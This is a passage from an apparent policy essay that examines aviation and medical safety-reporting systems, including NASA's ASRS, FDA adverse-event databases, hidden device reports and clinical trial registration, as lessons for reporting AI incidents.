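The pilot gets two protections. A use restriction bars the FAA from using the report, or information derived from it, to punish anyone. A limited safe harbour applies if the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way, perhaps from radar. The FAA can still investigate and record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions are met. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA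 must not have found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years. Finally, the pilot must be able to prove, with the stamped strip, that the report went to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

Pilots can't easily abuse the ban on derived information, because NASA doesn't tell the FAA who filed a report. The use restriction binds only the FAA, but a plaintiff would also have trouble getting a filer's name from NASA, which no longer has it. According to the FAA, nobody has breached the system's confidentiality since NASA began running it.

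A drawback of destroying the names is that once NASA has returned the identification strip, an analyst who notices a pattern two years later can't call the pilot to ask what the cockpit display looked like.

### When the regulator collected the reports itself

The FAA first tried to run the programme alone. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes how the agency launched its own version in the spring of 1975, which most aviation organisations opposed because of an earlier FAA project. From 1968 to 1971, the FAA had collected reports of near collisions in the air and promised immunity to those who filed them. After about a year it revoked the immunity, the number of reports fell dramatically, and the FAA eventually abandoned the project. Participants also believed that the agency had manipulated or left out some of their data.

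In 1976 the FAA brought in NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, as an "honest broker". Charles Billings counted 1,464 reports in NASA's first quarter, or nearly 500 a month. Reports had risen about tenfold, which would imply that the FAA had been getting around 50 a month. NASA sent out 130 alerts that quarter and got replies to 108 of them. In 70 cases, someone was taking action.

This is fairly strong evidence that people care who receives their reports, and weaker evidence that immunity matters to them. The FAA's own programme had also offered to waive penalties, so the waiver alone can't explain the jump. But other things changed at the same time. The FAA went to the pilots', controllers' and business aviation groups, made some changes they wanted and got them to recommend the system to their members. The groups also got seats on an advisory committee. NASA might have done much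 worse without their endorsement. The tenfold figure comes from 1979 testimony by John Leyden, the president of the air traffic controllers' union, who was then trying to save the immunity.

#### The fight over immunity

He had to defend it because Langhorne Bond, who then ran the FAA, wanted to abolish it. Under the original rules, one report protected everybody involved in an event, including people who hadn't filed. Bond told Congress that in 1976 and 1977 the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots and had to drop 116 others because of the immunity. At least one airline had handed its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to breaking a rule.

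Those 116 cases are the clearest available figure for how much the immunity weakened enforcement. Congressman John Burton objected that about 28% of the dropped cases had failed because the FAA didn't, or couldn't, ask NASA within 45 days whether a report existed. Even so, the immunity presumably spared some pilots who deserved a penalty.

Under a compromise the two sides reached in 1979, the waiver would cover only the person who filed, the FAA could still record a violation, and the pilot had to prove that the report was on time. Reporting grew afterwards, although supporters had feared that weaker immunity would choke it off. ASRS was receiving more than 5,000 reports a year in the late 1970s, and *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) puts the yearly number at about 32,000. Air traffic also grew in those years, so the increase doesn't prove that the change was harmless, but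 a reporting system can evidently survive without blanket immunity.

### What 2.3 million reports can show

By April 2026, ASRS had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That is about one alert for every 280 reports. Most reports are therefore useful, if at all, as part of a pattern or as a story another pilot can learn from.

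The yearly totals are easy to misread:

| Period | Reports a year |
|---|---|
| Late 1970s | More than 5,000 |
| 1997 | About 32,000 |
| 2014 | 90,100 |
| 2019 | 107,879 |
| 2020 | 65,656 |
| 2023 | 106,087 |

Reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) fell in 2020 because people flew less during the pandemic, not because flying became much safer. Most pilots no longer write to NASA directly, so the long-term rise in reports doesn't show that more of them trust it. In its *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing about the programme's paperwork, NASA expects about 126,000 ASRS reports a year, of which 107,100, or 85%, would come from airlines that forward their employees' reports electronically.

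The mix of people who file reports has also changed. Controllers filed 44.5% of the early reports, but only 266 of the 8,846 that NASA received in February 2026, about 3%. Controllers now have a separate reporting programme with its own protections, which probably explains part of the drop, though most reports already came from pilots by 1997. A researcher who used ASRS to study how controllers' mistakes have changed since the 1970s would therefore mostly be measuring changes in who files reports.

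*ASRS*, a paper NASA published around 2002, also warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of events, "although they are sometimes treated as such". They are better for explaining why something happened than for measuring how often it happens. In 1979, about 70% of the reports in the database contained information about human error, and a NASA official testified that people often told ASRS about mistakes they wouldn't admit to anyone else. Gabriel Accascina, whose CircleID essay on AI reporting draws on flying experience, reported a radio misunderstanding that no accident investigator would have seen, because "nothing dramatic happened".

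### The rest of the system

ASRS is the best-known part of aviation's reporting system, but it depends on several others:

| Part | What it collects | Who can read it | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Near misses and hazards | Anyone, for selected reports without names | NASA discards names; limited penalty waiver |
| Airline staff programmes | Employees' accounts of mistakes | The airline, the union and the FAA | Limits on discipline and penalties |
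| Airline flight data | Automatic readings from aircraft | A few airline staff; the FAA sees totals | Very few people can link a flight to its crew |
| ASIAS | Data pooled from many airlines and the FAA | Participants, mostly as combined figures | Agreements that limit use to safety |
| Accident investigation | Wreckage, recordings, interviews, documents | Everyone, once the board publishes | Courts can't use the board's conclusions in damages suits |

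#### Inside the airlines

Under an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), airline employees report mistakes to their own company. A committee with members from the airline, the union and the FAA reads the reports and tries to agree on a response, which is usually training or a procedural change rather than a penalty. It rejects some reports, including those of deliberate violations.

This complicates the lesson of 1976, because the regulator that pilots refused to write to now sits on the committee. Pilots apparently accept this arrangement when their union has negotiated the rules and has a vote. The weakness is that the airline holds the reports. NASA's paper warns that a company may be tempted to suppress findings that make it look bad, and that other airlines never learn from a report that stays inside one company. The United crew's warning did not reach TWA because it stayed inside United.

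Airlines also collect data that don't depend on pilots reporting what happened. In Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) programmes, software searches recordings of ordinary flights for events such as a landing approach that was too fast or too steep. The recordings usually don't show why the crew flew that way, so a gatekeeper, often a union representative, may contact them in confidence to ask.

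#### Pooling the data

Since 2007, the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) has combined these sources. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, holds the data as a third party. An airline can compare its rate of unstable approaches at a particular airport with the rate for other airlines without seeing any individual competitor's figures. If every airline has the same problem there, the airport's procedures are a more likely cause than the pilots.

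The analysis feeds into the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), in which officials and airlines choose the biggest risks and agree on voluntary fixes. The Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit, says this approach gets good results and avoids unnecessary enforcement, though the FAA still monitors airlines.

A 2011 Flight Safety Foundation article reported early signs that the NTSB's investigations of individual near collisions reduced risks quickly, though sometimes only locally, while analysis of pooled data could take years to change the whole system.

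#### When people die, the findings are public

Confidentiality mostly doesn't apply to accidents. An airline must report a crash, and its pilots can't use an ASRS form to keep their names from the investigators. The NTSB collects the recordings, the maintenance files and the crew's training history, then publishes a report that names the airline and explains what went wrong and why. The airline and the manufacturer can help establish the facts, but the NTSB writes the conclusions.

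American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions, including its statement of probable cause, out of damages suits. Airlines therefore have less reason to fight over the board's wording, and the public still gets to read it. Bereaved families can sue using the board's factual material and their own experts. The board also keeps cockpit voice recordings private, although it can publish transcripts.

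The board cannot impose its recommendations or punish anyone, but it can embarrass the FAA, which must answer each recommendation and explain any refusal.

Aviation isn't a simple precedent for either secrecy or openness, because it keeps names out of reports about events that hurt nobody but publishes detailed findings, including the company's name, about events that hurt someone.

#### Europe makes reporting compulsory

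The EU's Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and certain others to report listed types of event within 72 hours. Their employer then has 72 hours to notify the authorities. The employer must also analyse the event, send preliminary results within 30 days if it finds an actual or potential safety risk, and normally finish the analysis within three months. People can report anything else voluntarily.

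In return, the regulation limits punishment. Employers may not retaliate against staff over a report, and governments should generally not bring proceedings over inadvertent violations that they learned of only through a report. Neither limit covers wilful misconduct or a serious disregard of an obvious risk, and national criminal law can still apply. The reports go into a central EU database without names. Researchers and members of the industry can request information, and the public gets annual reviews.

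Denmark had already tried something similar in 2001, when it made reporting compulsory for aviation staff and promised them confidentiality and freedom from punishment. Its air traffic control company received 980 reports in the first year, up from about 15 the year before. The increase was even larger than NASA's, but it was partly due to the duty to report. The Danish and European rules show that reporting can be both compulsory and confidential.

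Few people in aviation argue for complete protection. "We're not going to have immunity nor should we," said Quinn, the vice chair of an international task force on the subject, at a Flight Safety Foundation seminar.

### Lexington, 2006

On August 27, 2006, a Comair jet took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky. The runway was too short, and 49 of the 50 people on board died. In 1993, another crew had lined up on the same runway by mistake before the tower stopped them, and a pilot reported it to ASRS. The report was public and the airport was easy to identify, so confidentiality had not hidden the problem. Before the crash, a single account of a confusing runway layout probably looked like thousands of others.

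The victims' families sued and asked for Comair's ASAP reports, which might have revealed what its pilots already knew about such mistakes. Comair refused, arguing that federal law protected the reports and that pilots would stop filing them if lawyers could read them. In 2008 a federal court in Kentucky ordered the airline to produce them. The court reasoned that the law on voluntary reports restricted what the FAA could release, and that Congress had not given airlines a similar right to withhold the reports in a lawsuit.

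A federal court in Florida had reached the opposite conclusion in 1997, after an American Airlines crash in Colombia, and recognised a limited privilege for such reports. A pilot who filed one in 2006 could not have known whether a later judge would recognise that privilege.

Congress strengthened the protection in 2012, but mainly against freedom of information requests to the FAA, so the change would not have helped Comair. Anyone who keeps identifiable reports depends on a court to protect them. If the same families had asked NASA for the names behind old ASRS reports, the agency would have had none to give them.

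It is hard to tell whether the Lexington ruling made pilots more guarded. ASRS received nearly three times as many reports in 2014 as in 1997, so reporting did not collapse. But a pilot can file a report to get the penalty waiver and still leave out embarrassing details, and the number of reports wouldn't show that.

### The survey that NASA wouldn't release

ASRS can't measure how often safety events happen, so NASA ran a survey that could. Between 2001 and 2004, its contractors telephoned nearly 30,000 randomly chosen pilots and asked how much they had recently flown and how many bird strikes, near collisions and other events they had experienced. Dividing the events by the hours flown would give a rate. The survey cost more than $8 million.

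In 2007 NASA refused the Associated Press's request for the results of its pilot survey, saying they could damage public confidence in the airlines and hurt their business. A person familiar with the survey told the AP that pilots had reported at least twice as many bird strikes, near collisions in the air and runway incursions (aircraft or vehicles where they shouldn't be on a runway) as other government monitoring systems showed.

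At a congressional hearing that October, NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, disowned the explanation about protecting the airlines and promised to publish what he could. NASA released redacted data on December 31 in a form that was awkward to analyse. It also said it had doubts about the survey's methods, and some of the rates did look implausibly high.

NASA could have addressed doubts about the methods by publishing the results with a warning, and it could have protected pilots' privacy by removing some details. Neither concern required it to withhold everything, and the reason it first gave was unrelated to both. NASA had faithfully protected pilots' confidentiality for three decades, but it was also willing to withhold results for the airlines' benefit. An organization that people trust with their names therefore still needs a duty to publish its findings.

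### The warnings before the Washington collision

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The NTSB later found that the airspace design posed an "intolerable risk". Under the existing routes, a helicopter at its highest permitted altitude could pass as little as 75 feet below a plane landing on one of the runways.

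In March 2025, investigators reported that the airport had handled 944,179 commercial flights between October 2021 and December 2024. On 15,214 occasions, or about one for every 62 flights, a commercial plane and a helicopter came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. Many of these encounters were probably routine for such a crowded airport. But in 85 cases, about two a month, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

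Voluntary reports and FAA data showed that, at least once a month from 2011 to 2024, a collision warning system told an airline crew to take evasive action because of a nearby helicopter. In more than half of those cases, the helicopter may have been above its altitude limit.

Pilots had reported the encounters and computers had recorded them, so the FAA had enough information to see the pattern, but it didn't act. Neither fear of punishment nor missing data explains why the route stayed open. After the crash, the board recommended closing part of the helicopter route whenever planes were using the runway, and the Secretary of Transportation did so immediately.

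More openness might have helped. Pilots' accounts of close calls with helicopters were already in the public ASRS database, but a few anecdotes are easy to dismiss. The count of 15,214 became public only after 67 people had died. The FAA could have published such counts every year for each airport without identifying any pilots, and a local newspaper or a member of Congress could then have asked about them.

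Publication doesn't guarantee a fix either. *Army Report Highlights Failures Leading Up to Fatal D.C. Collision* (Daleo, 2026) lists wrong altitude readings and inadequate training and monitoring among the causes the Army found in its own investigation. In November 2026, when the danger had been public for 20 months, Daleo described a National Academies study that found some of the hazardous gaps behind the collision still open (*New Report Highlights Continued Aviation Safety Concerns at Reagan National*, 2026). One of them is an unresolved conflict over altitude requirements on the routes (AIN, *Task Group*, 2026).

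### How much safer did the reports make flying?

Some safety fixes clearly began with a report. Eisenbraun describes a pilot approaching Las Vegas on a moonless night. A controller cleared him down to 3,500 feet and gave him a heading. The pilot asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before learning that it was 4,800 feet. NASA had already received a similar report. It told the FAA, which changed the procedures at Las Vegas. Nobody can prove that a plane would otherwise have hit the ground there, but ASRS helped remove a real hazard before it killed anyone.

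NASA also says ASRS contributed to larger changes, including training crews to question the captain and share information, the 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight, and automatic collision warnings. Other people were working on all of these, often in response to crashes, so ASRS deserves only part of the credit. NASA concedes that the number of accidents ASRS has prevented is "unknowable".

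Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated that an airline passenger's risk of dying fell 39-fold, from about one in 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Nearly everything about flying changed in that time. Engines became more reliable, and pilots practised emergencies in better simulators. Within weeks of the TWA crash, the FAA also ordered airlines to install devices that warn a crew when the ground is too close. Those devices are a more obvious explanation than a reporting database for any fall in the number of American planes hitting mountains over the following decade.

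The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* credits aviation's safety to technology, operating practices, regulation and a professional workforce. Reporting contributes to at least three of these, so its share of the credit is even harder to isolate.

CAST says it helped cut the risk of death on American commercial flights by 83% between 1998 and 2008. ASIAS began only in 2007, so pooled confidential data can't explain most of that drop. CAST based its first fixes largely on accident investigations, which were already public.

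Recent figures can't settle the question either. The Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) counts 15 fatal airliner accidents worldwide in 2024 and 12 in 2025, but deaths, including those on the ground, rose from 271 to 453. One large crash can change a year's death toll. Near misses are also hard to interpret, because serious cases and the total can move in opposite directions. *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the most serious American cases rose sharply while the overall number fell slightly.

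ASRS can be worthwhile even if warning devices, better engines and public accident reports deserve most of the credit for safer flying. NASA pays about $3 million a year to process the reports, or roughly $24 each. The US Transportation Department values preventing one death at around $13 million when assessing safety rules, so saving one life about every four years would justify NASA's spending. This comparison omits the airlines' own costs and the penalties that the FAA gives up, as well as the value of preventing injuries and aircraft losses. ASRS has demonstrably helped to fix hazards, so its benefits are probably well above its costs.

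## What medical databases achieved

NASA publishes a selection of pilots' reports and destroys the names. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates American medicines and medical devices, publishes millions of reports and identifies the product in each. These reports describe "adverse events", meaning anything bad that happened to a patient after a treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it. Bommasani and colleagues recommended a similar system for AI.

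Some medical data has also been kept secret. For about two decades, the FDA withheld millions of device reports from its public database, and drug companies could leave trials with unwelcome results unpublished. Outsiders later saw much of this information, so we can say roughly what they had lost without it.

### Who has to report

The three main collections are FAERS for drugs, VAERS for vaccines and MAUDE for devices. In March 2026 the FDA launched a single platform to replace them and several smaller databases, with device reports due to be added by the end of May. The platform publishes reports in real time, whereas the old drug database published them quarterly. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that the launch did not change what companies have to submit.

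| Database | Who must report | Who else may report | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAERS (drugs) | Manufacturers, within 15 days if an event is serious and not on the label | Doctors, patients, lawyers | Details of individual reports, without patients' identities |
| VAERS (vaccines) | Manufacturers, and vaccinators for listed events | Anyone | Details of individual reports, without patients' identities |
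| MAUDE (devices) | Manufacturers, usually within 30 days; hospitals, within 10 working days | Doctors, patients | Reports without trade secrets, patients' details or hospitals' names |

The old medical databases received about 6 million reports a year and cost about $37 million a year to operate, or roughly $6 a report. NASA spends about four times as much per aviation report, but its analysts may also phone the pilot who filed it.

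Device makers must report some near misses. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), a manufacturer must tell the FDA about a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. It must also keep a file explaining why it decided an event was or wasn't reportable, and let FDA staff copy it. These rules suggest that compulsory near-miss reporting, which GovAI wants for AI, is at least workable.

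#### A report is not a confession

Under the U.S. Code's *Safety report disclaimers*, a company that files a safety report does not necessarily admit that its product caused the harm, and it may deny this in court. Users must accept a similar statement before opening the new FDA platform. Reed Smith's *FDA AEMS* recommends that defence lawyers use that statement to challenge experts who rely too heavily on the data.

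This is much weaker than a use restriction. A plaintiff's lawyer may still try to show the report to a jury, and MD+DI's *The Admissibility of Medical Device Reports in Civil Litigation* says several courts have allowed it. The U.S. Code gives hospitals more protection by barring the use of their device reports in civil suits between private parties, unless whoever filed the report knew it was false.

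Manufacturers still file huge numbers of reports without that protection, because the law requires them to. They became more diligent after Congress added criminal penalties, following scandals over device makers that had reported too little. So protection isn't the only way to get companies to report. But a manufacturer can meet a deadline with a few bland sentences, so the number of reports doesn't show how candid they are.

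### How many events never arrive

Researchers can measure under-reporting by searching for cases more thoroughly, such as through hospital records, and checking how many reached the official database. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) collected 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of the reactions never reached the database. Serious reactions were missing only slightly less often, with medians of 80% to 95% depending on the setting. In Canada, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, doctors treated 674 cases of a life-threatening skin reaction over six years, and 4% of them were reported to the national programme.

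Vaccine reporting seems better. In *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, Miller, McNeil and colleagues compared VAERS reports with the electronic health records of several large healthcare organisations. VAERS captured between 13% and 76% of cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, depending on the vaccine. For Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, the range was 12% to 64%.

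After the 2009 swine flu vaccine, the health records contained 9 cases of Guillain-Barré in about 1.48 million doses, or 6.08 per million. VAERS had 86 cases for 64.6 million doses, or 1.33 per million. Dividing 1.33 by 6.08 gives a capture rate of about 22% for VAERS.

Some of these percentages are based on very few patients. The 64% figure, for a vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), depends on a single case in the health records. If the researchers had found two cases, the estimate would have been 32%.

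VAERS also captured a larger share of cases when officials pushed harder for reports. The share was highest for anaphylaxis after the swine flu vaccine, when the government was actively promoting the database. For Guillain-Barré after the same vaccine, VAERS captured about 55% of expected cases among men aged 17 to 44 in the armed forces, but only 15% among civilian men of that age. Miller and colleagues suggest that the military's reporting policy may explain the difference. The comparison rests on only five military reports and eight civilian ones, so the evidence that a firm reporting policy helps is tentative.

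### How a signal emerges

Analysts can't divide reports by patients, because they seldom know either number well. They usually compare reports with other reports instead.

Suppose a database holds 200 reports about product A, 20 of which mention fainting, and 10,000 reports about other products, 100 of which mention fainting. Fainting appears in 10% of the reports on A and 1% of the rest, so the reporting ratio is 0.10 / 0.01 = 10, which is high enough to justify a closer look at A.

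Then a television programme criticises A, and customers send in 200 more reports about headaches, rashes and bad taste. Fainting now appears in 20 of 400 reports, or 5%, so the ratio falls to 5 even though nobody's risk has changed. Another 600 such reports would lower it to 2, which is often the lowest value that counts as a signal. If the programme had instead been about fainting and had prompted 60 more reports of it, the ratio would have risen to about 31 (80 of 260 reports, against 1%).

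The ratio also doesn't measure how likely a patient is to faint. If the database receives 6% of cases, as in the median drug study, 20 reports mean about 333 people fainted. That is one in 300 if the drug has 100,000 users and one in 30,000 if it has 10 million, but the reports would look the same. A product that caused every side effect twice as often as its competitors could have a ratio of 1 for each side effect.

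*Association of Guillain–Barré Syndrome With Nonavalent Human Papillomavirus Vaccine* (González Mariño, 2026) applied a typical set of thresholds to VAERS: a ratio of at least 2, at least three cases, and a statistical test to rule out a difference that chance could easily produce. In *Temporal and disproportionality analysis of vaccine-associated Guillain-Barré syndrome*, four different methods all flagged the same 26 vaccines for the disorder. Once a vaccine is flagged, somebody still has to read the individual reports, which are often poor. Of the 42 reports of possible Guillain-Barré described in *Post-licensure safety surveillance of 9-valent human papillomavirus vaccine*, 28 either lacked enough information to judge or did not fit the definition.

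#### Fifteen infants in 1999

The best-known success of VAERS concerns RotaShield, a stomach-virus vaccine that the FDA licensed in August 1998. By July 1999, VAERS had 15 reports of infants with intussusception, a dangerous blockage in which the bowel folds into itself.

VAERS had received 15 reports, and 12 of the infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose. With about 1.5 million doses distributed, roughly 15 cases would have occurred by chance in the week after vaccination at the ordinary rate for infants. But VAERS misses many cases, so even 12 reports were a reason for concern. Health officials suspended their recommendation of the vaccine that month, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. Studies comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated infants then confirmed the link and estimated the risk at roughly one in 10,000. The trials before licensing had included only about 10,000 vaccinated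 infants, too few to detect such a rare effect reliably.

The reports prompted a question that researchers answered in later studies. VAERS has also produced false alarms. Deplatform Disease's *US Vaccine Pharmacovigilance* cites one that linked a meningitis vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome.

#### The "bad" batches

Opponents of vaccination have used the same public data to rank vaccine batches by number of reports, treating those with the most as the most dangerous. The Washington Informer explains that this is a mistake because batches vary greatly in size. A batch of 100,000 doses should have about 33 times as many reports as a batch of 3,000, even if the vaccine in both is identical.

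Readers can't correct for batch size, because manufacturers treat it as proprietary. Researchers generally have to ask each manufacturer how many doses it distributed. The number of doses should accompany the reports, which is a better lesson from this episode than the usual one, that raw reports are risky to publish. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about counts of AI incidents.

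### The stapler reports

Douglas Kwazneski was helping to remove an appendix in Pittsburgh when the surgical stapler, which cuts tissue and seals it in one movement, locked up. He later searched MAUDE for similar failures and found none, but when he surveyed leading surgeons, more than two-thirds had seen a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* explains why the database held so few reports. The FDA had given some manufacturers an exemption that let them send spreadsheets of injuries and malfunctions to a separate internal database. In 2016, the public database received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the internal one received nearly 10,000. Since the start of 2016, at least 1.1 million incidents of all kinds had gone into the internal database. Robert Califf, who had run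 the FDA until 2017, said he had never heard of the programme.

The programme had started as a way to save time. Thousands of device reports were arriving every month, many of them nearly identical, and about 15 people had to review them. A spreadsheet let the staff look for new problems or sudden increases in old ones. Shuren's *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*, which announced the end of the programme, says that it covered well-known risks, many already described on the product's label. The FDA granted 108 exemptions between 1997 and 2019.

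The Frontier Model Forum raises the same worry about the volume of AI reports. The FDA's use of spreadsheets was a reasonable solution up to a point, but the agency could have made them public and still saved as much time.

#### What was in the hidden database

After the investigation, the FDA revoked the last exemptions and published the data in June 2019. KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* counted 5.7 million incidents. Blood glucose meters accounted for 2.4 million and dental implants for 2.1 million, so nearly four-fifths came from two very common products. That supports the FDA's claim that much of the material was routine.

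The rest included more than 66,000 stapler incidents, nearly half a million problems with breast implants, and 176 deaths. The programme excluded deaths, except for some involving older heart valves, but 59 of the 176 fell outside that exception. Manufacturers appeared to have revised only eight of those 59 in later filings. Nobody outside the agency could see the entries, so such mistakes could easily go unnoticed.

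The two databases together showed far more stapler problems than individual reports alone. From individual reports, the FDA had counted about 41,000 problems with staplers and staples between January 2011 and March 2018, including 366 deaths and more than 32,000 malfunctions. A later FDA count, which ECRI's *4 ways to prevent harm from surgical staplers* quotes, added the hidden reports and covered a slightly longer period. It found 109,997 problems, including 412 deaths and 98,404 malfunctions. Deaths rose by an eighth while malfunctions tripled, so most of what surgeons had been missing was near misses.

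The secrecy also distorted competition. Medtronic, the market leader, used the exemption for its staplers until July 2017, while Ethicon, the other major manufacturer, said it had not. A hospital using the public database would have been comparing an incomplete record with a complete one. Medtronic reported about 1,000 problems with its staples in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018, after the exemption had ended. A reader who didn't know about the change might have thought the staples had suddenly become dangerous.

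An FDA panel recommended stricter regulation of staplers in 2019, and the agency tightened the rules in October 2021. The FDA says it had already been assessing the stapler reports, so the publicity may only have sped up its decision. But surgeons could have used the numbers years earlier, whatever the agency decided.

The replacement programme lets manufacturers report malfunctions, but not deaths or serious injuries, in quarterly summaries that appear in the public database. About 87% of device types are eligible. A summary of 156 events counts as one entry, so counting entries gives the wrong number of events.

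### Hospitals and the private report

Congress tried to make it safe for hospital staff to report mistakes by keeping their reports confidential under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A nurse who gives the wrong dose, like a pilot who descends too early, may not report the mistake if doing so could bring punishment.

A hospital can sign up with a patient safety organisation, which collects reports from many hospitals and looks for common causes. Suppose a nurse confuses two similar bottles. The hospital writes an analysis attributing the mistake to how the pharmacy stores them, and sends it to the organisation. With narrow exceptions, such as some criminal cases, nobody can obtain that analysis through a subpoena or a freedom of information request, or use it in court. The patient can still sue and get the medical record, which shows what the nurse gave and when.

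This protection is stronger than the one pilots have, and it would probably have kept Comair's reports from the families' lawyers after the Lexington crash.

Official reviews of the results are lukewarm. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, said it was too early to judge, because few of the 17 organisations it interviewed had begun to receive data. By 2019 the health department's inspector general found that 59% of general hospitals were taking part. Nearly all the participating hospitals considered it valuable, and 80% said the feedback had helped to prevent further harm. These responses are encouraging, but they are the hospitals' own opinions. Many of the hospitals that stayed out thought the scheme duplicated other safety work.

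The scheme has been much slower to spread lessons nationally. The Act called for a network of databases to combine reports from across the country. The network's first public figures appeared in June 2019, 14 years after Congress passed the law. The inspector general also found that some organisations did not use the standard forms, which makes their reports hard to combine.

There is also little sign that harm fell. From samples of medical records, the inspector general's reviewers estimated that hospital care harmed 27% of older and disabled patients on the federal Medicare programme in October 2008, and 25% in October 2018. The methods differed slightly and many other things affect hospital safety, but these figures don't suggest that the scheme had a large benefit in its first decade.

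Fear of lawsuits may not have been the main obstacle. In 2012 the same office reported that hospitals' internal systems had picked up only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients, partly because staff had not recognised them as something to report, a problem that legal privilege can't fix.

#### When a state wants the same report

Florida's voters gave patients a right to see records of "adverse medical incidents" in 2004, a year before Congress created the privilege. The two rules conflicted when a hospital in Jacksonville refused to hand over reports because it had placed them in its patient safety system. In 2017 the Florida Supreme Court ordered their release, reasoning that a document the state required could not become secret just because the hospital also sent it to a patient safety organisation.

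The ruling makes sense, because otherwise a hospital could hide almost anything by filing it with its privileged reports. But it means hospitals need to keep two sets of documents, a factual one for the state and a candid one for the analysts. Any law that combined compulsory AI reports with a privilege for voluntary ones would have to make the same distinction.

### Trials that nobody saw

Clinical trials are the medical counterpart of evaluation records. They are planned tests, and the company that hopes to sell the product usually pays for them.

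Suppose a company runs 20 trials of a useless drug, and each has a 5% chance of making the drug look effective by luck. On average, one will. If the company publishes only that trial, doctors will see one successful trial and no failed ones.

Erick Turner, a former FDA reviewer, and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the medical journals. The files covered 74 trials, of which the FDA considered 38 positive. Companies had published 37 of those 38. Of the other 36, they had left 22 unpublished and presented 11 in a way that made the results look positive. A doctor who read the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA's figure was 51%.

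Published articles also often leave out side effects. *Side effects are under-reported in peer reviewed journals* (Wise, 2016) describes a review of 28 studies that compared journal articles with unpublished documents about the same trials. A median of 46% of the published documents contained information on adverse events, compared with 95% of the unpublished ones.

#### Registering the test first

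The main remedy is to register a trial publicly before anyone knows its results. Since 2005 leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that were not registered in advance. A 2007 American law requires most drug and device trials beyond the earliest stage to appear on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. Each entry must state the main outcome the researchers will measure, so anyone can see if they later report a different outcome or no results at all.

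Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at 55 large heart disease trials that the US government funded. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with only two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their plans. Heart disease treatments had also improved by then, which makes further gains harder to find, but such a steep drop suggests that researchers previously had too much freedom to choose which outcome to emphasise.

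Results are normally due a year after a trial finishes collecting data on its main outcome. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues checked 4,209 trials whose results were due under the law. About 41% had reported on time, and 64% had reported at all. Companies did better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the government had not imposed any when the study was published in January 2020.

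This is the best available test of whether a legal duty can replace goodwill. The duty produced results for nearly two-thirds of the trials, including some that companies would surely have preferred not to publish, but without enforcement, results for more than a third remained missing. Registration at least made it possible to count the trials with missing results. Nobody can say what share of AI evaluations goes unpublished, because no one registers them beforehand.

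#### Europe publishes the full reports

A summary on a website can still leave out a lot. In 2014, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the EU, decided to publish the clinical reports that companies submit when applying for approval. These reports can run to thousands of pages. Companies may propose deleting commercially confidential passages, but the agency decides which deletions to accept.

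In the first year, it published about 1.3 million pages and accepted only roughly a quarter of the deletions that companies proposed on commercial grounds. Those deletions affected only about 0.01% of the pages. In Oregon, drug makers had made thousands of secrecy claims and nobody overruled them. Having a reviewer who rejects claims probably explains a large part of the difference.

The figures make the policy look more reliable than it has been. The EMA suspended most publication in 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam, and resumed only in September 2023, starting with new medicines. During the suspension, it still published reports on Covid-19 treatments and vaccines. The policy also does not cover drugs that a company abandons before applying for approval, though trial registers should still list their trials.

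Drug companies challenged the European Medicines Agency (EMA) over documents requested under the EU's freedom of information rules. PTC Therapeutics wanted to protect a clinical study report on a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease, and MSD Animal Health wanted to protect toxicology tests on a flea and tick medicine for dogs. Both argued that such documents should be presumed confidential as a whole.

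The EU's Court of Justice rejected both appeals in January 2020. It held that no general presumption of confidentiality protects such reports, and that a company has to identify the passages it wants to withhold and explain specifically how disclosing each one would harm it. A remote possibility that a competitor would benefit isn't enough. American freedom of information law has given companies more scope to withhold information since the Supreme Court's food stamp ruling.

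## Whether AI records can teach as much

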